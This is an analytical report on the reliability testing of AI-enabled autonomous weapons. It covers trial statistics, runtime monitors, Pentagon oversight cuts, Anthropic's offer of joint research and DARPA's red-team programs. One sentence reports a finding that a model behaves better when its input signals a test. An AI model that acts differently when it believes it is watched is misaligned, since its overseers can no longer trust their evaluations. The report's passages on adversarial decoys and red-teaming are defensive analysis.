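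The pace may also have achieved little. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Wood and colleagues mention a related concern that decision-support software may strengthen people's bias towards action. An officer with 300 proposed targets on a screen is more likely to ask which to strike first than whether to strike at all.

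The second reply, which has some merit, is that machines can prevent mistakes. After Minab, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some. A program can also compare old and new images of every site on a list each night, which no team of analysts could do.

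*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's arrival in Somalia in late 2017 reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm rose. The US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so this can't show that the software was the cause. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria. Maven worked as intended by spotting a vehicle that US personnel had missed, but it could not identify the people inside. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

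Mistaken strikes can also increase even when a smaller share of targets is wrong. Suppose a headquarters without AI considers 100 targets a day, 2 percent of them wrong, and its reviewers catch three quarters of the mistakes, so one mistaken strike gets through every two days. With AI, it considers 300 targets a day and only 1 percent are wrong, but the hurried reviewers catch just a third of the mistakes, so two mistaken strikes get through every day.

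Someone would have to count mistakes after the strikes to say which of these cases Central Command resembles. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. The Pentagon's investigation of Minab was nearly complete months before September, according to the officials involved. Palantir has changed its software since the strike, but the companies that supply Maven's language models still have no published findings to work from.

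## What would show that a weapon is reliable enough?

Amodei did not say how reliable a model would have to be for use in a fully autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but doesn't give a number either. Trials can't show that a weapon is reliable enough until someone sets that number, and the low rates of strikes on civilians that most people would want are very hard to confirm by trials alone.

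### Writing the requirement

A reliability requirement has to specify the task, the conditions, the errors that count and how often each may happen. For the drone in the valley, the task might be to find and destroy one type of radar. The conditions might be open, snow-free farmland in daylight, against an enemy that uses jammers and camouflage netting.

A test should report the rate of missed targets separately from the rate of strikes on the wrong objects, because reducing one tends to increase the other. A drone set to fire more readily will usually miss fewer radars but hit more farm vehicles. A single accuracy figure hides how often each error occurs. If 10 of 1,000 objects are radars, a drone that attacks nothing is 99 percent accurate but misses every radar. An army might accept missing one radar in five, because it can send another drone, but it should tolerate far fewer strikes on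 civilians.

An error rate also needs a unit, such as per vehicle examined or per flight. Suppose the drone wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it examines. If it examines 50 of them on each flight, it will wrongly attack at least one on about 5 percent of flights (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), which few commanders would accept. At 1 in 10,000 vehicles, this would happen on about 0.5 percent of flights.

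Some outcomes are hard to score. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then destroys a lone tank that may have belonged to the formation, testers can't record a success or an error until someone decides whether the original order still covered that tank.

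The Department of Defense defines the main error, an "unintended engagement", as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Its directive defines failure broadly enough to cover human error, jamming and decoys, so a manufacturer can't excuse a mistaken strike by blaming enemy deception. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job.

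The directive does not define what is acceptable. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds that post, so his office could have proposed the kind of threshold that was missing from the dispute. Each weapon could have its own threshold, since a ship's gun at sea is so different from a drone over farmland that a single number for every weapon would make little sense. The Pentagon has good reason to keep the rate of missed targets secret, since an enemy could use it, but much less reason to hide what rate of strikes on civilians it would tolerate.

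### What the directive requires of testers

The directive's testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. Developmental tests show engineers whether the design works. In operational tests, troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, which must include "adaptive adversaries" taking feasible countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour.

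The forces must keep testing a weapon after its first operational trials. They must collect data and, when the software changes, check that critical safety features still work. The directive describes a weapon as a set of operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, with a table showing which state can follow which. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change to the table may require new trials of the whole weapon.

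The military services run most of the tests. Michael's office oversees developmental testing, and the department's digital and AI office issues guidance on testing AI. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets standards for operational tests, approves test plans for major programs and judges whether the weapons met the standard. A separate Department of Defense manual covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

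In 2023 the department changed the purpose of this testing. It had been to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, and it is now to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre called the new wording softer. It is also more accurate, because no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work as expected. But "sufficient" means little without a number, and the directive says only that the standard should match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

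The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules. A weapon with a waiver would still have to be tested, although three senior officials would no longer have to confirm before fielding that the tests had been done.

### How many trials?

If a weapon makes a certain error with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without the error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would therefore get through 3,000 trials without the error about 5 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Testers who see no such errors in 3,000 trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, after *n* trials without the error, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*.

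Three hundred clean trials would look impressive on a test range, but they show only that the rate is below 1 in 100. If errors occur, the testers need more trials to reach the same conclusion:

| Rate to rule out | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
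| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

Testers have to choose a column before they start. If they extend the test whenever an error occurs, the weapon gets several chances to pass and the confidence drops below 95 percent. If engineers correct the fault behind an error, the earlier trials tested different software, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

The test can also fail weapons that meet the requirement. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. A manufacturer that wants a good chance of passing has to build a weapon much better than the requirement or pay for a longer test that allows some errors.

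Thousands of trials are less expensive than they sound because testing the choice of target doesn't require a live warhead. The drone can fly over the valley with a dummy payload and record what it would have attacked. But a trial counts towards the civilian error rate only if the drone encounters something it must not hit, so the testers need thousands of encounters with farm vehicles, buses and lorries in varied surroundings.

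### Why the result may not hold in war

The formula assumes that each trial is independent. Suppose testers fly the drone past 100 farm vehicles a day for 30 days and it attacks none of them. All the encounters on one day share the same light and weather. If low sun on wet metal confuses the drone, testers learn hardly more from 100 encounters on a dry, cloudy day than from one. In the worst case, they have 30 independent results instead of 3,000, and the upper bound is about 1 in 10.

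Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per day and *ρ* measures how alike one day's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 trials a day and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 3,000 encounters count as about 275 independent ones and the bound is roughly 1 in 90. Nobody can estimate *ρ* well when the drone has made no errors, so testers would do better to add days and valleys than more flights past the same vehicles.

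Even when trials are independent, an enemy can change the conditions so that the measured error rate no longer applies. Suppose the drone mistakes a lorry for a radar whenever the lorry carries a certain metal frame, as 1 in 2,000 lorries did in the trials. The drone would meet a limit of 1 error per 1,000 lorries. But an enemy who discovered the weakness could fit frames to half the lorries in the valley to draw fire away from its radars, and the drone would then attack those lorries.

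This is why the directive's phrase about adaptive adversaries matters. The testers can give a team of engineers time and money to fool the drone, fix the weaknesses the team finds, and let the team try again. The exercise shows how much effort an enemy would need and whether fixing one weakness makes the drone more vulnerable to another trick, though it doesn't produce a failure rate.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. That is sensible against an enemy who changes decoys every few weeks, but each change to the weapon makes earlier trials less relevant, so an army that reprograms often can rely less on their results.

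### What a general-purpose model adds

Testers can list the operating states of an ordinary drone and try every permitted change from one to another. They cannot do this for a language model, because it accepts almost any text and its response depends on all the text it has received. Nobody can specify the correct response to every possible report either. Testers can sample reports from past operations, but these may not resemble the reports the model would receive in the next war.

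Updates are a bigger problem for these models than for most weapon software. Wei and Shu note that even a beneficial update can change the kinds of errors a model makes, so they want armies to be able to keep one version and return to an earlier one. Hegseth aims to have new models in service within 30 days of release. To complete 3,000 trials in that time, testers would have to run 100 every day, and 30,000 trials would require 1,000 a day. They would have to start over with each new model.

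If officers phrase the same order in 20 ways and the model responds differently to some of them, trials with one phrasing are weak evidence of how it will respond to the other 19. The simplest remedy is a fixed form in which an officer fills in only the area, the time and the type of target. This makes the model easier to test, but it removes much of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive.

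A model may also behave better when its input indicates a test. Chupilkin found this by adding a single sentence to the input. Testers could replay sensor data from real operations instead of inventing scenes. They could also run the model alongside a working headquarters, without showing the staff its output, and compare its choices with theirs. At 300 targets a day, this would produce 3,000 comparisons in ten days. The comparisons would not be independent, and the staff's choices are not always right. For example, a model that agreed with Central Command's staff about the site in Minab would have been counted as correct.

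### Limits outside the model

Simulation lets testers run a million flights overnight and vary the sun, the smoke and the traffic. It is better at finding errors than at estimating how often they would happen in real flights, because anything the simulation leaves out, such as mud on the camera, is missing from every run. Testers can check for such gaps by flying some of the simulated scenes in reality and comparing the results. They can also use the simulated failures to decide where to fly next.

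An army can also use the directive's limits on area and time to give the weapon fewer opportunities to make an error. Suppose a commander limits the drone's search to 20 minutes in a part of the valley where it will meet two civilian vehicles instead of 50. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 vehicles, the share of flights that hit a civilian vehicle falls from about 5 percent to 0.2 percent, even though the drone is no better at recognising vehicles.

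If a small separate program enforces such limits, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that it never sends the arming signal outside given coordinates, but they can't prove that the drone will attack only radars. The proof about coordinates also depends on an accurate position, and an enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals could make the drone calculate that it is still in the valley when it has left.

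A runtime monitor is a program that watches the weapon while it operates and can stop it. For example, it might disarm the drone if a second sensor disagrees with the camera, or if the image is very unlike anything in the training data. If the monitor catches 90 percent of the remaining errors, the drone in the example would hit a civilian vehicle on about one flight in 5,000. Testers can show that a monitor misses fewer than one error in ten by testing it on 29 errors, provided it catches them all. That is far fewer than the trials needed to show the combined rate directly. But if the drone has completed 3,000 clean trials, testers have no errors from those trials to use. They would have to provoke some with decoys, and those errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

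Somebody also has to decide what happens after the monitor intervenes. A drone over farmland can usually turn back, but if a monitor shuts down a gun protecting a base from incoming missiles, people there may die. Wei and Shu make a similar point about models that become unavailable, warning that a system that always shuts down may be safer but is "strategically brittle".

All this evidence can be brought together in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with the evidence and assumptions behind each step. For the drone, the main claim might be that fewer than one flight in 1,000 will hit a civilian vehicle. Traffic surveys would support the figure of two vehicles per flight, field trials would support the error rate, and the provoked errors would support the monitor's success rate. The estimate of one flight in 5,000 leaves some margin, which is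 needed because each of the three figures could be wrong.

The most useful part of a safety case may be its list of conditions that would invalidate it. An estimate of two vehicles per flight, for example, is wrong on market day. A new software version invalidates the field trials, and a new type of decoy may invalidate both the trials and the tests of the monitor. A commander can check these conditions before launch, but can hardly do so with a certificate of reliability alone.

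### Aviation and nuclear weapons

Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody establishes this with test flights, because it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 800 years with 1,000 aircraft each flying ten hours a day.

Engineers instead divide the aircraft into parts, measure how often each part fails and add backups. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. For the most critical software, developers have to trace the code back to written requirements and test it against them. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report faults and investigators publish the causes of accidents.

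This method doesn't suit learned models well. No line of a model's code corresponds to a requirement to spare farm vehicles. Two copies of a model are not independent backups, and the same smoke may confuse even two different models. A weapon also faces an enemy who looks for its weaknesses, unlike an aircraft in bad weather. Accident reports are harder to obtain too. The Pentagon, for example, has still not released its findings on Minab.

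The American rules against accidental nuclear explosions are a closer precedent in that they show the Pentagon can set a tolerated rate for a catastrophe. Since the late 1960s, designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash. They do this mainly with simple physical devices that block the firing signal, much as a runtime limit would block a drone's arming signal. The comparison doesn't extend to choosing targets, because a nuclear safety device only has to block every signal until the proper one arrives, while the drone has to attack the radar and spare the lorry beside it.

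### Who checks the evidence?

A manufacturer wants its weapon approved, and the commander who ordered it usually wants it soon, so someone independent of both has to check the safety case. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has done this for more than four decades. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a USNI News report that DOT&E's budget would fall by 80 percent.

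Hegseth said that DOT&E slowed the delivery of weapons by doing redundant work that the law did not require. He had a point, since the services run their own tests and DOT&E adds another layer. Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* agreed that weapons might arrive faster but feared the loss of independent oversight.

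*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examines the results of the staff cuts. The testing office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, recovering about a quarter of those it had lost. Land warfare fell from 19 positions to 5, while the cyber program lost only one of its ten. The number of weapon programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Each position therefore covers nearly four programs on average, up from three. The increase would have been larger if the office had not stopped overseeing about 90 programs.

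GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff said they had too many programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Some staff feared that the services would use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid certain operational tests. Directive 3000.09's testing rules still apply on that route. They also apply to weapons that DOT&E does not oversee, but for those weapons there may be no independent office checking whether the services follow the rules.

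The Pentagon reorganised its work on autonomous weapons again in September 2026 with Hegseth's Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* recommends watching a new office for unmanned systems for developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. Troops who test and use the same drones will probably find practical faults quickly. But a task force that has to deploy drones has a reason to pass them, which makes DOT&E's outside view more valuable.

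Two days before he launched the project, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also accept each other's test results, and officials will grant interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

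Sharing results makes statistical sense because ten bases with 300 clean trials each have 3,000 between them. But the results can be combined only if the bases tested the same version in similar surroundings. A system that never fired at a civilian aircraft in tests over an empty desert may do so at a base beside an airport, so officials would have to count a new location as a material change. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable when drones are already attacking a base. That risk would be a much weaker reason to give interim approval to a drone that searches farmland for radars.

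## What joint research on weapons reliability has been proposed?

Anthropic says it offered to work directly with the Pentagon on making AI reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon did not accept. Amodei described the offer in one sentence of his February 26, 2026 statement, as research and development "to improve the reliability of these systems". He gave no budget or schedule, and didn't say what test a model would have to pass.

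### What is on record about the offer

In a CBS interview two days later, Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to help develop the technology and prototype it "in a sandbox", a closed environment where failures do no harm (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He said the Pentagon wasn't interested "unless they could do whatever they want right from the beginning".

The offer also appeared in Anthropic's bid for the Pentagon's $100 million contest for software that commands drone swarms by voice, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint as *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026). An unnamed person familiar with the bid said it included a joint research program on "safely developing and evaluating autonomous weapons capabilities". The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg couldn't find out why.

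This may be the offer Amodei meant, or he may have made a separate one in the negotiations. The difference matters because a contest jury can reject a bid for many reasons unrelated to the research it proposes. Google left the contest on February 11, a few weeks after submitting its own proposal, so the bids probably went in during January. In either case, if Bloomberg's source is right, Anthropic had proposed joint research well before Hegseth's ultimatum and did not invent the idea for a public statement.

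Pentagon officials have said little about the offer of joint research. Emil Michael described the negotiations at length to Pirate Wires and on the podcast that SecurityWeek covered, but neither published account mentions the offer. He did say that the department and other regulators already had many restrictions and safety qualification tests, so he may have thought that a supplier's research would add little. On the day of Amodei's statement, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Security Management. If so, the joint research would have had nothing to study. But Michael said the next week that he needed a partner on autonomy who was "not going to wig out in the middle". A research program that Anthropic could leave whenever it disliked the results would have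 given him the same worry.

Amodei's explanation for the refusal is plausible. According to a summary by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department maintained that it, not a company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. An official who agreed to study whether Claude was ready for a use would have partly conceded that Anthropic could withhold Claude from that use until it was ready. However, only Anthropic's side has given this account, and the company left the offer out of its complaint's description of the negotiations, although the offer would have supported its claim to have bargained in good faith.

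Nobody has published the offer itself, so it is unknown who would have paid, who would have owned the results, whether Claude would have chosen targets in the sandbox, and whether Anthropic promised to lift its restriction if the results were good.

### The drone-swarm contest

US Special Operations Command and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, launched the contest in January 2026. The first of its five phases involves only software. Later phases use real drones and add "target-related awareness and sharing", and the last covers everything from "launch to termination". A defence official said that how people and machines interact would directly affect the drones' lethality.

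xAI was not the only frontier developer to bid in its own name, as it had first seemed. ThePrint and Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) describe bids by Anthropic and Google as well, and The Decoder reports on the breadth of xAI's part.

| Developer | Reported role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude would turn a commander's intent into instructions and coordinate the drones | Not selected |
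| Google | Not reported | Selected, then withdrew after an internal ethics review |
| OpenAI | Turns voice commands into digital instructions, as a partner in two bids by defence companies | Both bids selected |
| xAI, with SpaceX | Works on the whole project | Selected |

According to Bloomberg's source, Anthropic thought the work it bid for was acceptable partly because a human could monitor the swarm and stop it. Directive 3000.09 classes a weapon as autonomous even if a person can stop it, so Anthropic may have been reading the word "entirely" in its restriction quite narrowly. The source also said that Claude would make no targeting or weapons decisions, which is a stronger reason to consider the work acceptable. But the software would have coordinated drones, and another company's program might later have let those drones choose targets. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter, took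 the bid as a sign of how far Anthropic was willing to go, according to GZERO Media (2026).

As reported, the phases describe what the swarm should be able to do but set no limit on how often it may attack the wrong target. The organisers could add reliability requirements to each phase. For example, before moving from software to real drones, a team might have to show that its system never sends an attack order after the operator says stop, even if the operator is shouting over an engine or two officers give conflicting commands. That would also test OpenAI's modest part of the work, since a translator that turns "don't engage" into "engage" can cause a mistaken strike without choosing a target.

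### Research the Pentagon already pays for

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has three programs that cover parts of the problem.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. It focuses on AI in ground vehicles and drones that the forces expect to field soon. The team's methods include corrupted training data, patterns that fool a camera, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. It can combine these in ways that a laboratory studying only one kind of attack would miss. In the valley, for example, it might paint a pattern on a lorry's roof so that the drone mistakes the lorry for a radar, then jam the second sensor that would have revealed the mistake.

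DARPA's AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) is more mathematical. Testers can measure how a model performs on the examples they try, but they mostly guess how it will perform on others. DARPA wants to test the hypothesis that mathematical methods can guarantee something about a whole class of problems, such as all lorries at dusk, from measurements on some of them. Any such guarantee would depend on assumptions about what belongs to the class, and an enemy will look for cases that fall outside it.

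Researchers in DARPA's ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) are developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. For example, a radar beside a stopped bus would be a much harder case than the same radar alone in a field, and a commander could learn that a drone was ready only for the easier one. DARPA says the program does not build weapons, and it pays for advice on the ethical, legal and social questions. The contractors include the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. They work from the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, so the benchmarks could show whether a weapon follows those principles, but not whether the principles are strict enough.

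A joint program could use SABER's red team, AIQ's mathematics and ASIMOV's graded scenarios. But DARPA did not design any of the three to settle a dispute with a supplier, and none includes a rule for lifting a restriction when a model reaches a certain score.

Outside experts have also proposed closer cooperation. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, and two colleagues argued in 2020 that the Pentagon should spend more on research into testing machine learning and develop standards with industry. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) recommended that the Pentagon write an ethical framework for AI with companies, universities and foreign partners. Both proposals assume that the supplier wants to sell the capability. Anthropic's offer was unusual because the company would have studied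 a use that it forbade.

### The nuclear precedent

Anthropic has already done sensitive research with another part of the government. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing whether Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic says this made it the first frontier developer to have a model evaluated with the Department of Energy in a Top Secret environment.

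After the testing, the work turned to a safeguard, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, the agency supplied a list of warning signs that was safe to share. Anthropic used the list to generate several hundred artificial conversations. The classifier caught about 95 percent of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. In real use it raised some false alarms, including on conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic added a check that looked at related conversations together.

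The same division of knowledge would suit weapons research. An army could describe the features of a misleading report without revealing how it intercepted the original, and a developer could build thousands of test reports from that description. Artificial reports would not be enough, because the artificial conversations in the nuclear project did not predict the false alarms. For a drone, someone would have to repeat the tests with real sensor data.

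But the NNSA and Anthropic both wanted a model that doesn't help people build nuclear weapons, and nobody's right to use Claude depended on the score. Errors in the nuclear classifier also usually result in a wrongly flagged conversation, which a reviewer can correct afterwards. Joint research on weapons reliability would be much harder to run because a pass would strengthen the Pentagon's case for using the model, while a failure would strengthen Anthropic's case for forbidding that use.

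### What a workable program would contain

To learn whether a frontier model at headquarters can safely assign targets to drones searching a valley, a developer and the Pentagon should test it in that role, not on board the drones, where it would be too slow. They should also have officers work through the same cases, because studies of language models in war have mostly lacked a human comparison. If the model sends drones to the wrong vehicle in 2 percent of cases, it matters a good deal whether officers do so in 1 percent or 6 percent.

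The program should also include targeting support. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that the definition of such weapons is manageable but leaves a troubling grey zone. His examples are Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly used AI to generate huge lists of targets for people to approve. The same experiment could cover both uses at little extra cost. Some officers would see the model's list before deciding and others wouldn't. Researchers could then count how many of the model's mistakes each group caught.

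The department would have to share data, since it holds the drone video, the intelligence reports and the findings from past strikes, but it should keep some back for testing. If it has 2,000 recorded scenes, it could give the developer 1,000 for finding and fixing faults and keep the others sealed for the final test. An error rate of 1 percent on the shared scenes and 5 percent on the sealed ones would show that the model had mostly learned the specific examples it was given. The sealed scenes also become less useful as a test each time they are used, because the developer learns something from every score. The testers would therefore need to limit the number of attempts and keep adding new scenes.

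Testers should also run every scene several times. Anthropic told the court that a model can give two different answers to the same prompt because it draws each answer from a probability distribution. Suppose two models both make errors in 5 percent of runs. The first has a 5 percent chance of error on every scene, and the second is always wrong on the same 50 scenes out of 1,000. Testers who ran each scene only once could not tell which kind of model they had. If the random errors are independent, taking the majority answer from three runs cuts the first model's error rate to about 0.7 percent. The second model's error rate stays the same, but engineers can look for what the 50 scenes have in common and avoid using the model in such cases.

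After tests on recorded scenes, the model would direct drones with dummy payloads at a classified test range. It should run on the range's own servers so that the developer can't see classified data from outside or change the model between tests. Cleared engineers from the company could work there and take home descriptions of the failures without the classified details. A red team with its own budget would then try to make the model fail. The team would need some freedom to choose its methods, because if the developer or the program office had to approve each attack, it would probably find only the weaknesses that the approvers already expected.

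Both sides would have to agree on failure thresholds for mistaken strikes, missed targets and refusals of lawful orders before the first sealed test. They should also agree on whether a narrow failure allows one longer test, planned in advance.

Independent judges would have to score the result. The Pentagon's testing office is an obvious candidate, although Hegseth cut its staff sharply in 2025. A national laboratory could also do it. So could the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, if it had help from weapons experts. The judges would need the raw records and the right to report to Congress. Independent scoring would also make the project less dependent on trust, which had become the central problem by August. The government was then arguing that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", as quoted by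 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The rules on publication should also be agreed early, because officials will be less willing to accept them after an embarrassing result. The program could publish the limit on civilian strikes, the number of trials, the general conditions and whether the model passed. It could keep secret which decoys worked and how often the drones missed a radar. If the program office wanted to withhold more, it would have to persuade the judges.

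The developer would probably have released a newer model by the time this work was finished. But the sealed scenes, the range and the red team's experience could be reused, so assessing a second model might take weeks instead of a year or more.

### Contracts, data and ownership

US law already allows agreements suited to joint research. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory and a company work on a problem together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay the company. The Pentagon uses other transaction agreements for research and prototypes. These are flexible contracts exempt from most of the usual federal purchasing rules.

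| | CRADA | Other transaction for a prototype | Ordinary defence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each side bears its costs; the company may pay the laboratory | The government, sometimes with a share from the company | The government |
| Inventions | Each side usually owns its own; the government gets a free licence to use the company's, and the company can license the laboratory's | Negotiable | The company usually keeps ownership and the government gets a free licence |
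| Data and software | Largely negotiable; the laboratory can withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years | Negotiable | Standard clauses, under which the government's rights depend largely on who paid for development |
| If it works | The military needs a separate contract to buy the product | Production can follow without a new competition, if the original award was competitive | Depends on the contract |

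Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies for his thesis. These decision-makers found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting process, and they preferred agreements that are flexible, negotiated and quick to award. Bowne therefore favours other transactions. His argument is about attracting companies, but a program like this one also aims to keep the research separate from the purchase. Other transactions make it easy to move from prototype to production, which helps most projects but here would give everyone involved a reason to want the system to pass its tests. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) avoids this problem, but the company would have to cover its own costs, so it suits a large developer better than a university or a small firm.

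Anthropic's 2025 deal with the Pentagon was an other transaction agreement, under which the two sides were to identify uses for Claude and eventually design a prototype. They could probably have added a reliability study to it, so the lack of a suitable contract does not explain why the Pentagon turned Anthropic down. The exclusion that the appeals court upheld in September is now a larger obstacle. It concerns procurement, and by law a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) isn't a procurement contract, so the exclusion may not strictly forbid one. But officials who have declared Claude a supply chain risk are unlikely to install it on a classified range, so another developer would be a more realistic partner for now.

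Under any agreement, the parties would have to settle who controls the model's weights, any version retrained on military data, and the records of the model's failures. The developer would want to keep the weights, which are its main asset. The department would want to share the failure records with other suppliers, who might otherwise each have to discover the same fault separately. Control of the retrained version would be the hardest to settle, because that version would combine the department's data with the company's technology and might be good enough to use. Without a clause limiting it to research, the department could argue that it had paid for a working product and was free to field it. Anthropic probably wanted such a clause, and Amodei's remark about doing "whatever they want right from the beginning" suggests that the Pentagon didn't.

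### Objections

Joint research on reliability may also help build the weapons it is meant to make safe. A drone that has learned to spare farm vehicles is also better at finding radars, and the sealed test scenes that expose its faults can guide the next round of training. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to design weapons, so its engineers would be helping the Pentagon with something the company doesn't allow its other customers to do. The partners could reduce the problem by working only on tests, shut-off mechanisms and ways to detect when a model faces conditions it can't handle reliably. They can't remove it, and Amodei, who spoke of helping to develop the technology, did not claim otherwise. Whether the research does more good than harm depends mainly on what the Pentagon would do without it. Better tests will probably save lives if the Pentagon would field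 such weapons anyway, but if it is holding back because they are unreliable, solving that problem will bring the weapons sooner.

The research would need independent judges and sealed tests because, as critics may point out, a supplier shouldn't judge its own product. The developer should still take part, since it knows things about its model that outsiders would take months to discover, such as which kinds of prompts make it overconfident. Anthropic could be biased in either direction, because it would earn money from a pass, while a failure would vindicate what it has told the public and two courts. Inviting a rival developer to attack the model would help, since the rival would have the skill to find faults and no wish to hide them.

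Many people object to autonomous weapons for reasons that reliability testing cannot address. The Holy See has long called for a moratorium on them, and Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. *Amicus Brief (Catholic Theologians)* (2026), filed in Anthropic's Washington case, also cites his warning about a "technological dictatorship". Reducing a drone's error rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 would not answer the objection that only a person may decide to kill.

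Amodei told CBS of a related worry, that a single person or small group might control an army of 10 million drones, and said society had to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no". Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, which can deter a ruler from turning an army on its own people. A perfectly reliable drone army would remove this check, so greater reliability would increase this particular danger. A joint program could study some remedies, such as requiring two officers to authorise a large attack or keeping records that nobody can alter, but it couldn't settle who should have authority over the drones.

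Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. The Pentagon has still not released its findings on the school in Minab, so outsiders have little reason to expect it to publish a weapon's failures voluntarily. A developer might also use a secret result to reassure customers who could not check it. Publication rules would help only if the judges could enforce them, and a department that controls classification could still delay or dilute what they publish. The judges' right to report to the congressional committees, whose members and cleared staff can read classified findings, may therefore be worth more than a promise to inform the public.

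Finally, the offer may have been a way to postpone the decision. A company can avoid saying yes or no by asking for more research, and Anthropic named no date or threshold that would have ended the study. The Pentagon could also misuse research, by calling a weapon experimental while gradually putting it into service. A fixed end date would address both problems. After 18 months, for example, the judges would have to report, and the developer would have to either lift its restriction for the weapon or publish its reasons for keeping it.

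### Would a pass oblige the developer to lift its restriction?

Legally, it would do so only if the contract required it. A company can refuse to sell a product even if it is reliable, just as a chemicals firm can refuse to supply an effective poison for executions.

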